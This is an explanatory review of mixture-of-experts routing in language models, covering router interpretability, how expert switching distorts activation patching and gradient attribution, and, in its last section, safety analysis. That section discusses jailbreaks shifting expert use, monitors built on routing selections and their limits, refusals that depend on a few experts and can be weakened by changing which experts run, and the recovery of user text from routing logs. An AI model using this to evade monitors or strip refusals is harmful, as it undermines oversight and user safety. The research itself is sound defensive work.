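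Three language models also rated nearly all the experts for coherence on a scale of 1 to 10. Each gave the cosine version an average score 0.12 to 0.18 points higher, but the differences were not statistically significant. They classed 44% to 54% of experts as specialising in syntax, such as punctuation, suffixes and function words, and a smaller share as specialising in topics.

Cosine routing made some patterns more regular. In the last layer, the tokens of a multi-token word went to the same top expert 46.9% of the time, compared with 44.3% under ordinary routing.

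Anyone can inspect a cosine router's decisions by comparing a hidden state with the anchors, which the study presents as the main advantage of cosine routing. This advantage is limited, because an ordinary router's scores are just as easy to compute, and the method of Li and colleagues traces them to their sources. An anchor is also a vector of 512 unlabelled numbers, so someone still has to find out which tokens lie close to it.

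In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) combine cosine routing with the single-neuron experts from their comparison of fixed and learned routing. Each expert reads one direction in the hidden state and writes along another. They can list the words an expert makes more likely by comparing its output direction with the model's vocabulary. One expert promotes "before", "after", "prior" and "earlier", and another European capitals.

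One paper describes single-neuron experts as having a single meaning by construction, but its inspection of all 8,192 experts found that 65% were moderately polysemantic. About 15% were clear specialists, 8% turned one kind of concept into another, such as a verb stem into a suffix, and 12% mainly absorbed very common tokens and fragments. An expert with one neuron performs a simple operation, but a person may still be unable to name its purpose.

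The word lists also come from the experts' outputs, not the router, so the same technique would work on single-neuron experts under an ordinary router. Ternovtsii and Bilak found that they could steer experts about as well with either kind of router. They claim the benefit of the cosine router is that its anchors let them find an expert for a given purpose without first running examples through the model. Their models were small, and it is unclear whether anchors would be as readable in a model the size of DeepSeek-V4.

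### Explaining whole routes

Even if a single expert serves many purposes, the combination of experts selected across several layers may have a clearer meaning. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (2026) argues that each selection sorts tokens into broad categories and that different layers sort them in different ways. A sequence of selections can then identify a narrower category, just as knowing someone's profession, town and age narrows down who they are.

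The study recorded routes through layers 8 to 16 of gpt-oss-20b for about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish. Tokens with identical routes often had related meanings even when they came from different languages. One such group contained "cholesterol", "sugar", the Chinese word for blood lipids and the Spanish word for fat. Another contained the brand names Adidas, Lenovo and McDonald.

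The study also divides the hidden state into a "control" part, which carries the routing signal, and a "content" part. It reports that the control part reflects a token's role in the meaning of the text, while the content part preserves the identity of the word. It concludes that the route, rather than the expert, is the natural unit for interpretability. *What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) builds on this idea and distinguishes routes tied to format, such as that of the colon in clock times, from routes tied to concepts such as religion or money.

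This clarity comes partly from how specific a route is. Choosing 4 of 32 experts allows 35,960 selections in each layer, or about $10^{41}$ routes through nine layers. Counting only the top expert in each layer still gives about 35 trillion routes. Tokens that share a route have probably had similar hidden states in all nine layers, so one would expect their meanings to be related. This fits Wang and colleagues' argument that routing mainly reflects the geometry of hidden states. The route may still be a convenient label for a group of similar states, even if it doesn't cause their similarity.

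Specific routes are also hard to study in practice, because there are so many possible routes that many may occur only once even in a large sample. A single occurrence can't show whether a route has a consistent meaning. A useful explanation would have to group similar routes, which requires deciding which differences between them matter. Lasy and colleagues also suggest that routes or sets of experts may be easier to interpret than single experts, but they leave this to future work.

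Hash layers can't contribute to this kind of explanation, because their selections don't depend on what a word means in its sentence. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the English and Spanish words for "fat" have separate rows in the routing tables, so they would share a route through the first three layers only by chance or if DeepSeek had arranged the tables that way. A search for routes that follow meaning would have to start at the fourth layer.

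## What happens when researchers change activations

Researchers test explanations of a network by changing its activations and observing how the output changes. If a later layer has a learned router, the intervention can also send the token to different experts, which makes the result harder to interpret.

In activation patching, a researcher runs the model twice and copies an activation from one run into the other. Suppose a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", but fails after the researcher adds noise to the embedding of "France". If copying one layer's output from the clean run into the noisy run restores "Paris", that layer's output carries information necessary for the answer.

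Ablation removes a component's contribution, for example by setting its output to zero.

Researchers add a steering vector to the residual stream to change a model's behaviour in a particular way. They commonly compute it from the difference between activations on inputs that show a trait and inputs that don't (*MASCing*, 2026). To make a model write more formally, a researcher could subtract its average hidden state on casual text from its average on formal text and add the result while the model writes.

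All three methods change the hidden state that later learned routers take as input. The measured effect can therefore come from the same experts receiving a different input or from different experts running.

### Splitting an effect in two

In the earlier example with three experts, adding $(0, 0.2)$ to the hidden state $(1.0, 0.9)$ made the learned router switch from expert 1 to expert 2. Suppose that expert 1 returns $2(h_1 + h_2)$ and expert 2 returns $-(h_1 + h_2)$, and ignore the gate weights. The layer's output is then:

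| Hidden state | If expert 1 runs | If expert 2 runs |
|---|---|---|
| $(1.0, 0.9)$ | 3.8 | −1.9 |
| $(1.0, 1.1)$ | 4.2 | −2.1 |

With the learned router, the output moves from 3.8 to −2.1, a total effect of −5.9. Write $Y(h, S)$ for the output with hidden state $h$ and selection $S$, and $h'$ and $S'$ for their values after the change. Then

$$Y(h', S') - Y(h, S) = \underbrace{Y(h', S) - Y(h, S)}_{\text{selection held}} + \underbrace{Y(h', S') - Y(h', S)}_{\text{effect of the switch}}$$

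The first part is +0.4 and the second is −6.3. In a hash layer, $S'$ always equals $S$, so only the first part occurs. Someone who saw only the total in the learned layer might conclude that expert 1 lowers its output in response to the change, when it actually raises its output.

The split depends on the order of the changes. Switching the experts and then changing the hidden state gives −5.7 and −0.2, which also add up to −5.9, but now the hidden state's share is negative. The earlier order is more useful for comparing the two kinds of routing, because the part measured with the experts held fixed is what a hash layer would produce.

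### Why gradients miss the switch

A model has too many components for researchers to rerun it for every change, so they often estimate the effects from gradients. The simplest estimate is the gradient of the output times the planned change. In the example, the gradient at the starting point is 2 for each number in the hidden state, so the estimate for adding $(0, 0.2)$ is 0.4.

That equals the held part exactly because expert 1 is linear; for a real expert, the match would be approximate. The −6.3 is missing because top-k selection has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, as it does in training. The method therefore treats a learned router as if it were fixed, and this can't be seen from the estimate alone.

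Sampling more gradients doesn't solve the problem. Integrated gradients, a common refinement, averages the gradient over many points between the original and the changed state. If we add $(0, 0.2)$ gradually, the output changes at a rate of +0.4 until the halfway point, where experts 1 and 2 tie, and at a rate of −0.2 afterwards. The average is +0.1, but the output actually changes by −5.9 because it also drops by 6.0 at the halfway point, from 4.0 to −2.0.

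Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, give the general rule. Let $f(t)$ be the output after a fraction $t$ of the change, with switches at $\tau_1$ to $\tau_J$. Then

$$f(1) - f(0) = \int_0^1 f'(t)\,dt + \sum_{j=1}^{J} \big[f(\tau_j^+) - f(\tau_j^-)\big]$$

where $\tau_j^-$ and $\tau_j^+$ mean just before and just after a switch. Estimates from derivatives approach the integral as the number of samples grows, but they never include the jumps. The jumps can be small or cancel out, so how much they matter is a question for experiments.

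### How often selections change

Xu and colleagues tested how swapping experts affects answer scores in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma4-26B-A4B, which both use eight routed experts per token. They chose three layers in the second half of each model. In two or three of those layers, they replaced one active expert with an inactive one at the last position of a multiple-choice question. They then measured how much the gap between the model's scores for two answers changed.

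Across 24 questions with 32 combinations each, at least one later selection changed in 91.5% of cases in Qwen and 83.5% in Gemma. The selection changed in an average of 3.18 layers in Qwen and 2.27 in Gemma, out of at most ten layers where it could change.

They also ran every edit a second time with the later selections held at their original values, while the gate weights could still respond. The table shows the average size of the effects and the average error of an estimate based on first and second derivatives at five points:

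| | Qwen, free | Qwen, held | Gemma, free | Gemma, held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of effect | 0.108 | 0.098 | 0.401 | 0.372 |
| Error of estimate | 0.0553 | 0.0002 | 0.1215 | 0.0014 |

The estimate was almost perfect when the selections were held fixed, but when the routers could change them, its error in Qwen was about half the size of the effect it was meant to predict. Using 20 points instead of five on a subset of the edits lowered the error from 0.05692 to 0.05691.

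Xu and colleagues warn against reading the first row as evidence that switching accounts for only about 9% of the effect in Qwen. They also found that the free and held effects of the same edit differed by 0.058 on average, more than half the size of a typical effect. Some switches strengthen an effect and others weaken it, so the two averages end up close together. In both models, the estimate's error is nearly as large as this per-edit difference, as one would expect if the estimate captured the held part and missed the switching.

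These figures may not apply to steering vectors, since replacing experts in several layers is an unusual edit. The test also covered only one position in the text.

Xu and colleagues propose a better predictor, which uses the recorded outputs of the model's experts to estimate the effect of later switches. It cut the error by 60% to 63% in Qwen and 22% to 47% in Gemma, depending on the set of questions. In the less precise BF16 format, the reductions on one set were only about 6% and 14%. The predictor is also slow. For 32 edits to Qwen, it took about 112 seconds per question, while running the edited model took 2.3 seconds. For now, running the edited model is the better way to find the effect of a few edits.

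Measuring one router at a time takes less compute. *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) suppresses part of a router's input and counts how often its top two experts change. The new selection doesn't reach later layers, so the count leaves out any switches the edit could cause there.

### Replaying the original selections

Researchers can separate the effect of switching experts from the rest of an edit's effect by recording which experts the routers select in the unedited run and forcing the edited run to use the same ones, as routing replay does in reinforcement learning. A second edited run, in which the routers select experts as usual, gives the total effect. The difference between the two edited runs is the effect of switching.

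The drawback is that the held run puts the model in a state it would not enter by itself. In the example, the held run sends $(1.0, 1.1)$ to expert 1, although the router would choose expert 2. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Are Experts Misrouted?* that the training loss scores only the route the model takes, so training may never have tested expert 1 on hidden states like this one. The held run helps show what expert 1 does, but it doesn't predict how the edited model would behave. In a hash layer, the two runs would be identical.

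Replay also needs a recorded expert selection for every position, so it only works on a fixed text. If a steered model writes a token that the original run didn't, the recording has no selection for it. A hash layer doesn't have this limit, because its table has a row for every token the model might write.

Researchers must also decide whether to keep the gate weights fixed. Xu and colleagues let them change in response to the edit, which matches how DeepSeek's hash layers work. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (2026) fixes both the choice of experts and the gate weights, because it tests whether the experts themselves use the direction that the router uses. It removes this direction from the selected experts' inputs and compares the effect with that of removing other directions. If the router had also received the edited input, changes in routing would have obscured the experts'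 own response.

Freezing the selections doesn't always fix gradient methods. Integrated gradients should add up to the total change in the output, and Nguyen (2026) measured the shortfall in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*. On some architectures, the shortfall nearly vanished with frozen routing but persisted with recomputed routing. On the models with softmax routers, it did not settle at a low level either way.

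A researcher could also try to keep an edit from changing the router's scores by removing from the steering vector the "control" part that *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* separates out. This is feasible for one layer of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, where at least 3,840 independent directions leave the raw scores unchanged. But every layer has its own scoring matrix, and 16 matrices of 256 rows are enough to cover all 4,096 dimensions. A vector that left the scores of all 40 learned routers unchanged would probably have to be zero.

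### Patching single experts

Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, used patching to test whether a single expert supports the recall of a fact. For one of their prompts, "Virginia State Route 33 is located in", they measured how much higher the model scored "Virginia" than "Milan". Adding noise to the embeddings of the road's name reduced this gap. They then copied the output of one expert layer from the clean run into the noisy run, at the last token position.

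In Qwen3-30B-A3B, patching layer 44 restored the preference best. Restoring only the contribution of the layer's expert 69 gave 51.4% of the layer's average recovery over 128 facts not used to choose the expert, far more than the other active experts gave. A patch from a different fact gave no recovery, so the expert supplied something specific to the fact. But restoring its contribution never made the correct word the model's first choice.

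In Mixtral, by contrast, the expert that Lu and colleagues singled out recovered less than the one that ran alongside it, but the two together recovered more than other pairs of experts. A layer can therefore matter for a fact without any single expert being responsible.

Lu and colleagues calculated each expert's contribution under the routing that occurred in each run. If expert 69 ran in the clean run but not in the noisy one, its contribution to the noisy run counted as zero, and the patch added its entire clean contribution. Some of the recovery may therefore come from restoring an expert that the router dropped because of the noise. Lu and colleagues caution that their results do not show what would happen if the router could choose a replacement.

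Patching a hash layer would avoid this ambiguity only when the corruption is noise added to the embeddings. The noise doesn't change the token IDs, so the layer uses the same experts in both runs. Researchers also corrupt prompts by substituting a different name, which changes the token IDs and can therefore change which experts the hash layer uses at those positions.

### Steering and removing experts

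Ternovtsii and Bilak did the reverse of replay, changing which experts were selected while leaving the experts' input alone. This corresponds to moving from 3.8 to −1.9 in the earlier table. Their cosine router selects experts using a compressed hidden state, which they shifted towards the anchor of a chosen expert.

Steering towards an expert for words such as "before" and "after" raised the probability of time words in 43 of 44 prompts, with a median increase of 321%. For place names, the median increase was 56% over 39 prompts. Ternovtsii and Bilak then tested an ordinary linear router by adding a number to the chosen expert's score. This raised the probability of place names by 293%. In the same test, steering with the cosine router raised the probability of time words by 107%. They call the two increases comparable. The test shows that steering works with both routers, but not which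 one responds more, because the increases are for different kinds of words.

Steering two experts in the same layer at once weakened both effects. The effects on time words and place names were +567% and +44% when the experts were steered separately, but only +41% and +35% when they were steered together. A shift towards one anchor changes the scores of every expert in the layer, so the two shifts interfered. When the experts were in different layers, the effects were almost as large as they had been separately.

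They also removed experts in two ways, both of which researchers might call ablation. The first was to set an expert's vectors to zero. After "The patient was diagnosed with a serious", zeroing one expert cut the probability of "brain" from 15.6% to 3.9%. The second was to block an expert from being selected, which lets another expert take its place. Blocking one time expert lowered the probability of time words by 33.7%, and blocking one geography expert lowered the probability of place names by 23.2%.

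Zeroing an expert's output and blocking the expert can give quite different results. In the example, zeroing expert 1 would change the output from 3.8 to 0, whereas blocking it would bring in expert 2 and change the output to −1.9. In DeepSeek's hash layers, no other expert is brought in unless someone adds it to the row, but the choice of method still affects the weights. In the simplified row for "bank", expert 17 has a weight of 0.64 and expert 203 has a weight of 0.36. Zeroing expert 17's output leaves expert 203's weight at 0.36, while deleting expert 17 from the row raises expert 203's weight to 1.

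As a control, Ternovtsii and Bilak blocked random experts and found no effect. This control is weak because an expert chosen at random from 1,024 was probably already inactive. Lu and colleagues made a fairer comparison by using other active experts from the same layer.

These experiments used models with under 100 million parameters and one neuron per expert. *What MoE Routing Controls* reports a similar experiment in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which adds a fixed bias to the scores of experts along a whole route, chosen because tokens of a certain kind are often routed to them. Biasing routes tied to a format changed what the model wrote, while biasing routes tied to a concept made related words more probable but had little effect on the text. This is possibly because a format, once started, reinforces itself. Experiments that measure only next-token probabilities, as Ternovtsii and Bilak's did, could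 therefore overstate how much control steering gives.

Steering through the router also can't control shared experts. The method in *Routes of Reasoning* (2026), for example, changes the router's scores and recomputes the selection but leaves shared experts unchanged. In a DeepSeek hash layer, changing the scores would alter only the gate weights. Forcing a different expert to run would require editing the token's row in the table, which would affect that token in every sentence.

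The "elephant in the room" test in *The Expert Strikes Back* involves no intervention, so it cannot change which experts are selected, although the paper presents it as causal attribution. The test estimates each expert's contribution from a normal run, which leaves out the expert's effects through later layers, including its influence on their routers. The paper recommends checking its labels with ablations.

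### Edits to DeepSeek-V4

In DeepSeek-V4, only the first three layers use hash routing, which keeps the selection of experts fixed. After an edit in the first layer, the second and third layers still run their usual experts, but the 40 learned routers in Flash's later layers receive the altered activations as input. In Zhu's experiments, a change in rounding was enough to replace an expert in the fourth layer, so a deliberate edit could easily do the same.

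An effect measured at the model's output therefore reflects both causes, even when the edit is in a hash layer. To isolate the effect with expert selection held fixed, a researcher could measure the hidden state at the end of the third layer, or reuse the unedited run's expert selections in the other 40 layers.

Steering is also more complicated in this model because its residual stream has four strands. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* that the strands carry different information in Flash and that an attention or expert layer typically draws on about two of them. The effect of a steering vector therefore depends on which strand it is added to.

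Zhao and colleagues also switched off the mixing between strands. Doing this in the last 21 layers raised perplexity by 1.9%, while doing it in the first 22 raised it by 41.4%, from 11.16 to 15.78. They took this as evidence that mixing matters mainly in the early layers, which is plausible because the late layers barely mix the strands. But the early edit also changes the inputs to all 40 learned routers, while the late edit affects at most 21 of them. Zhao and colleagues measured perplexity and task scores but didn't track expert selections, so some of the 41.4% may come from tokens going to different experts. Repeating the early edit while holding expert selections to the original ones would show how much.

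## What routing can and cannot tell a safety analysis

Someone checking a deployed model for harmful behaviour often cannot edit its activations and rerun it. They may have only a log of the text and of which experts ran on each token. How much information the expert record adds to the text depends on how the model chose the experts.

### How much a record of selections can hold

In a hash layer, the token ID determines the expert selection, so an analyst who already has the text learns nothing from it. A record that can take $M$ values carries at most $\log_2 M$ bits, and fewer if some values are more common than others. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 129,280 token IDs, and its three hash layers all look up the same ID, so together their selections carry at most about 17 bits per token.

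The true figure is lower than 17 because some tokens are much more common than others. In the earlier example of a balanced table, six tokens each made up between 5% and 40% of the text. They carry 2.28 bits on average, compared with 2.58 if all six were equally common. The table divides them between two experts, so the choice of expert carries only 1 bit.

A learned layer in the same model chooses 6 of 256 experts for each token, which gives a much higher limit:

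$$\log_2 \binom{256}{6} \approx 38.4 \text{ bits per token}$$

Over 40 learned layers, the limit is more than 1,500 bits. Real routers probably stay well below it. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, calculated the same limit for gpt-oss-20b as 363 bits per token over 24 layers. When they estimated the information in each layer from real text, the total was 206 bits. This total is still an upper bound, because it repeatedly counts information that several layers share.

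Some of this information can reflect context. Ternovtsii and Bilak tested their small model on the word "bank" in "muddy river bank" and in "The central bank". Of the experts that ran in either phrase, only 14% ran in both at the first of three routing steps, and 33% did at the last. A single pair of phrases is weak evidence of typical overlap.

The model computes learned expert selections from the text, so they contain no facts about the input that the text lacks. They do give the analyst a partial result of the model's computation, such as a sign that it treats a particular "bank" as a riverbank. The routing log adds information that the text could never supply, but only when the model itself has changed, for example through fine-tuning (further training on new data) or an edit to its activations.

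### What the expert numbers leave out

Gate weights carry information about activations, even in DeepSeek's hash layers. In the earlier example, "bank" used the same two experts in both sentences, but with different weights. The actual model uses six weights per token in each hash layer. Their sum is always the same, so five of them can vary independently with the hidden state. A log that records only which experts were used omits this information.

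A record of which experts were selected can also hide whether an expert mattered if it leaves out the weights. *What MoE Routing Controls* reports an experiment that added experts associated with religion to the selections in Qwen3-30B-A3B's middle layers. At a weight of 0.55, religious words became 3.45 times as probable as usual, but at 0.27 their probability showed no clear change, even though the recorded selections would be the same.

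### Logs that give away the text

The numbers of the experts a model selects for each token can reveal what a user wrote. Nuriyev and Kulp trained a transformer on 100 million tokens of web text to reconstruct the text from gpt-oss-20b's expert selections. On new passages of 32 tokens, it recovered 91.2% of the tokens exactly. A simpler network that used each token's selections separately recovered 63.1%. They did not test reconstruction when only some layers are visible, and they have not established how well it works on long passages.

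Reading text from a hash layer's log might need no training. If DeepSeek filled its tables at random, nearly every token ID has its own set of six experts, and anyone can look up that set in the published weights. Any four of the six numbers would usually identify the token. Nuriyev and Kulp found that replacing some expert numbers with random ones made reconstruction less accurate but didn't prevent it. A small amount of such noise would protect a hash layer's log even less.

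So an outsider who doesn't have the text can learn a lot about it from these selections, though they are useless to an analyst who already has it. Nuriyev and Kulp recommend protecting such logs as carefully as the text itself, which seems right for both kinds of routing.

### The safety case for fixed routing

Fixed routing, as in a hash layer, is appealing for safety analysis, but it guarantees less about the model's behaviour than it might seem to. An auditor can read the whole routing table before anyone uses the model. Fine-tuning can't change the expert selections while the table stays frozen, and disabling an expert directly affects a known set of tokens.

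A program could quickly audit the three tables in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which hold about 2.3 million expert numbers, and find rows that someone had changed or an expert that serves only a few rare tokens. But the tables don't show what the experts' parameters do, and there are about 19 billion of them in the same three layers.

A row in the lookup table also cannot be harmful in itself. The word "kill" has the same row in a threat as in "kill the process", an ordinary computing instruction. Whether a model should refuse depends on the whole request, which the lookup does not use.

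The protection against fine-tuning is more substantial. Kim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, studied how fine-tuning changes learned routing on harmful requests. They compared the router's softmax scores before and after:

$$D = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is expert $i$'s score in the original model and $q_i$ is its score in the fine-tuned one. In the three models examined most closely, this drift grew during training, even when the training data was harmless. More drift was associated with more unsafe answers.

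In most of these experiments, fine-tuning changed only matrices in the attention steps. The routers' matrices stayed the same, so their scores changed only because the hidden states did. A learned router can therefore select different experts even when its parameters are frozen, which can't happen with a frozen table.

However, a larger drift in scores can leave the same experts running, while a smaller one changes them. Suppose four experts have scores of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, and the layer uses the top two. If fine-tuning swaps the first two scores, the drift is 0.39 but the same experts run. If it swaps the second and third scores, the drift is 0.15, but expert 3 replaces expert 2. With a frozen table, fine-tuning can't change which experts run, but it can still change the weights.

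Kim and colleagues' defence, SafeMoE, penalises this drift on 100 harmful instructions during fine-tuning. They tested it on data that mixed dialogue summaries with harmful examples. Without the defence, OLMoE gave unsafe answers to 62% of harmful requests, according to an automatic classifier. SafeMoE reduced this to 5% and made training about 2% longer. When the main task was writing database queries, it reduced unsafe answers from 64% to 17%.

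These results do not show that the change in routing caused the unsafe answers. When only the attention matrices can change, the penalty has to work by keeping hidden states closer to their original values, which also gives the experts more familiar inputs. Running the undefended model with its original expert selections held fixed would show how much of the harm came from routing.

A more basic objection is that ordinary language models can also lose their refusals during fine-tuning. Kim and colleagues note that most earlier defences were designed for such models. These models have no routing that could drift, so freezing the selections is evidently not enough to keep a model safe.

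Knowing which tokens an expert serves helps a tester choose prompts. Ternovtsii and Bilak blocked experts they had associated with number words and with linking words such as "moreover", and saw almost no effect, because the router rarely chose those experts on the test prompts. A tester whose prompts rarely reach an important expert could wrongly conclude that it does nothing. A hash layer's table shows which tokens to include in the prompts.

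The list of tokens shows only where the effect of disabling an expert begins, because attention carries the changed results to other positions, and the learned routers may route tokens differently as a result. Later layers could cancel a harmful tendency that an auditor found in a hash layer, or produce one that was absent there. Disabling the expert also affects every harmless use of the same tokens.

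Early layers may be the wrong place to look for safety problems. In OLMoE, Kim and colleagues found much more drift in the upper layers, and applying their penalty only to the upper half worked about as well as applying it everywhere. *What MoE Routing Controls* reports that promoting religion experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B affected religious words only in the middle 16 of its 48 layers. If DeepSeek-V4 is similar, fixing the selections in its first three layers protects routing only in the layers where it matters least for safety.

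### Using learned selections as a monitor

Learned routing selections could help detect harmful requests or unusual internal states. The model already computes them, and they take up little space. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, each expert's index fits in one byte, and a token's whole route takes 258 bytes. The hidden states entering all 43 expert layers would take about 352,000 bytes at 16 bits per value. The difference is smaller for a monitor that uses only one layer's hidden state, which takes 8,192 bytes.

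*Task-Conditioned Routing Signatures in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) reports that a linear classifier identified a prompt's task type with more than 92% accuracy, using only counts of how often each expert ran. This accuracy doesn't show that the expert selections captured anything beyond vocabulary, because different tasks also use different words. Counts from a hash layer would probably separate code from ordinary prose too, since the layer always sends a given programming symbol, such as a bracket, to the same experts.

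Harmful and harmless requests often share a vocabulary, which makes them harder to separate. *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (Siddiky, 2026) compared ten prompts of each kind. Mixtral has 256 experts across its 32 layers. It took 176 of them to account for 80% of expert use on the harmless prompts, and 174 on the harmful ones. For most experts, use did not differ clearly between the two groups.

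Twenty prompts are too few to support a firm conclusion, and Mixtral's expert selections carry unusually little information. Choosing 2 of 8 experts gives at most 4.8 bits per layer, about an eighth of the limit for a learned layer in DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A router with more experts might separate the groups better.

*SAFEx* (2025) covers more models, including Qwen3-30B-A3B, Mixtral and an early DeepSeek model. It also tests jailbreaks, which are harmful requests reworded to get past a model's refusals. The study counted how often the models used each expert on plain harmful requests, jailbreak versions of the same requests, and harmless prompts. Jailbreaks shifted use towards different experts, while plain harmful requests and harmless prompts produced similar patterns. A monitor based on such counts might therefore respond more to unusual wording than to harmful intent, although unusual wording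 can itself be a useful warning.

The study also identified experts that it associates with recognising harmful content. Linear classifiers, each trained on the outputs of one of these experts, separated harmful from harmless prompts better than classifiers trained on randomly chosen experts nearby. This gives less support for monitoring which experts are selected than it seems to, because the classifiers used the experts' outputs, which contain far more information than a list of which experts ran.

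The study's choice of experts is also open to question. It selected those that ran often on both plain harmful requests and jailbreaks, without excluding experts that ran just as often on harmless prompts. Some of the selected experts may therefore run often whether or not a prompt is harmful.

Random experts are an easy comparison to beat. A monitor needs to do better than one that uses the text or the hidden states. Let $Y$ be whether a request is harmful, $h$ the hidden state at a learned router, and $S$ its selection. The router computes $S$ from $h$, so

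$$I(Y; S) \le I(Y; h)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. At any one layer, the best possible detector based on selections cannot beat the best possible detector based on the hidden state. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) reports that hidden states show distinctive patterns on jailbreaks in eight models, and that these can support detection without retraining the model.

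Selections could still work better in practice. A short list may be easier to learn from when there are few examples, and a log of whole routes may cover layers that a hidden-state monitor leaves out. A convincing test would train separate detectors on the text, hidden states and selections from the same prompts, then try all three on kinds of jailbreak absent from the training data. *SAFEx* makes no such comparison in its test of these experts, and Siddiky compared patterns of expert use without building a detector.

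Routing selections may be most useful when combined with other signals. *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (2026) describes a classifier that combines routing with hidden states and attention to flag hallucinated tokens. Good results from the classifier would not show how much the routing contributed. *From Routing Signals to Selective Review* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that accept images. A detector uses their routing to select the follow-up prompt that asks the model to review its answer.

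A learned router's selections could also reveal changes to the model. A developer could run the same test prompts before and after an update and compare which experts the router selects. The stability of fixed routing is attractive to an auditor, but it makes this test useless, because a hash layer with an unchanged table would select the same experts however much the rest of the model had changed.

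The developer would have to use the same software both times, since the rounding differences that Ma and colleagues measured could hide a real change or be mistaken for one. Matching selections would not prove the model was unchanged, because fine-tuning can alter what an expert does without altering when it runs.

### Refusals that depend on a few experts

Some mixture-of-experts models appear to rely on a small number of experts when they refuse harmful requests. *SAFEx* associates between 2 and 12 experts with refusal in each of four models, including 12 of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B. *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2026) identifies experts linked to a behaviour by comparing how often each one runs on paired inputs, such as safe and unsafe examples. Controlling those experts improved safety by up to 20% and faithfulness by up to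 27% across six models and 11 benchmarks, without fine-tuning.

This dependence is also a weakness, because changing which experts run can weaken a model's trained refusals.

Lists of such experts are not very stable, so *SAFEx* samples prompts repeatedly and keeps only the experts that rank highly in every sample. Without that step, it identified 15 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B instead of 12. Counting how often each expert is selected also leaves out attention and shared experts, where part of a refusal might originate.

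It is also unclear whether mixture-of-experts models are less safe than ordinary ones. In the *SAFEx* tests, jailbreaks lowered the refusal rate of Qwen3-30B-A3B by 48.4 percentage points, compared with 27.8 for Qwen3-32B, an ordinary model from the same family. But the ordinary model uses about ten times as many parameters per token, so routing may not explain the difference.

The degree of dependence may vary between designs. *What MoE Routing Controls* reports that promoting religion experts made religious words more probable in Qwen1.5-MoE but had no effect in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The paper suggests that no single expert handles a concept in DeepSeek because its experts are small and some are shared. Shared experts can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen1.5-MoE also has them. *SAFEx* also found experts associated with refusal in an earlier DeepSeek model with the same basic design.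 These results don't show how widely refusals are spread over the experts in DeepSeek-V4.

Safety training should not depend on a few experts. Kim and colleagues' defence only partly achieves this. It keeps sending harmful requests to the experts that handled them before fine-tuning, and it made the routers favour those experts even more strongly than in the original model. This protects against routing drift but may make safety depend more on those experts.

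Developers could also vary which experts run while training refusals, so that more of the network learns to refuse, and then test whether the model still refuses when the usual experts do not run. A separate check on the model's output would still work if the experts failed. Replacing learned routers with fixed tables would not remove the need for these measures, because training could still concentrate refusals in a shared expert, in attention or in the experts assigned to the most common tokens.
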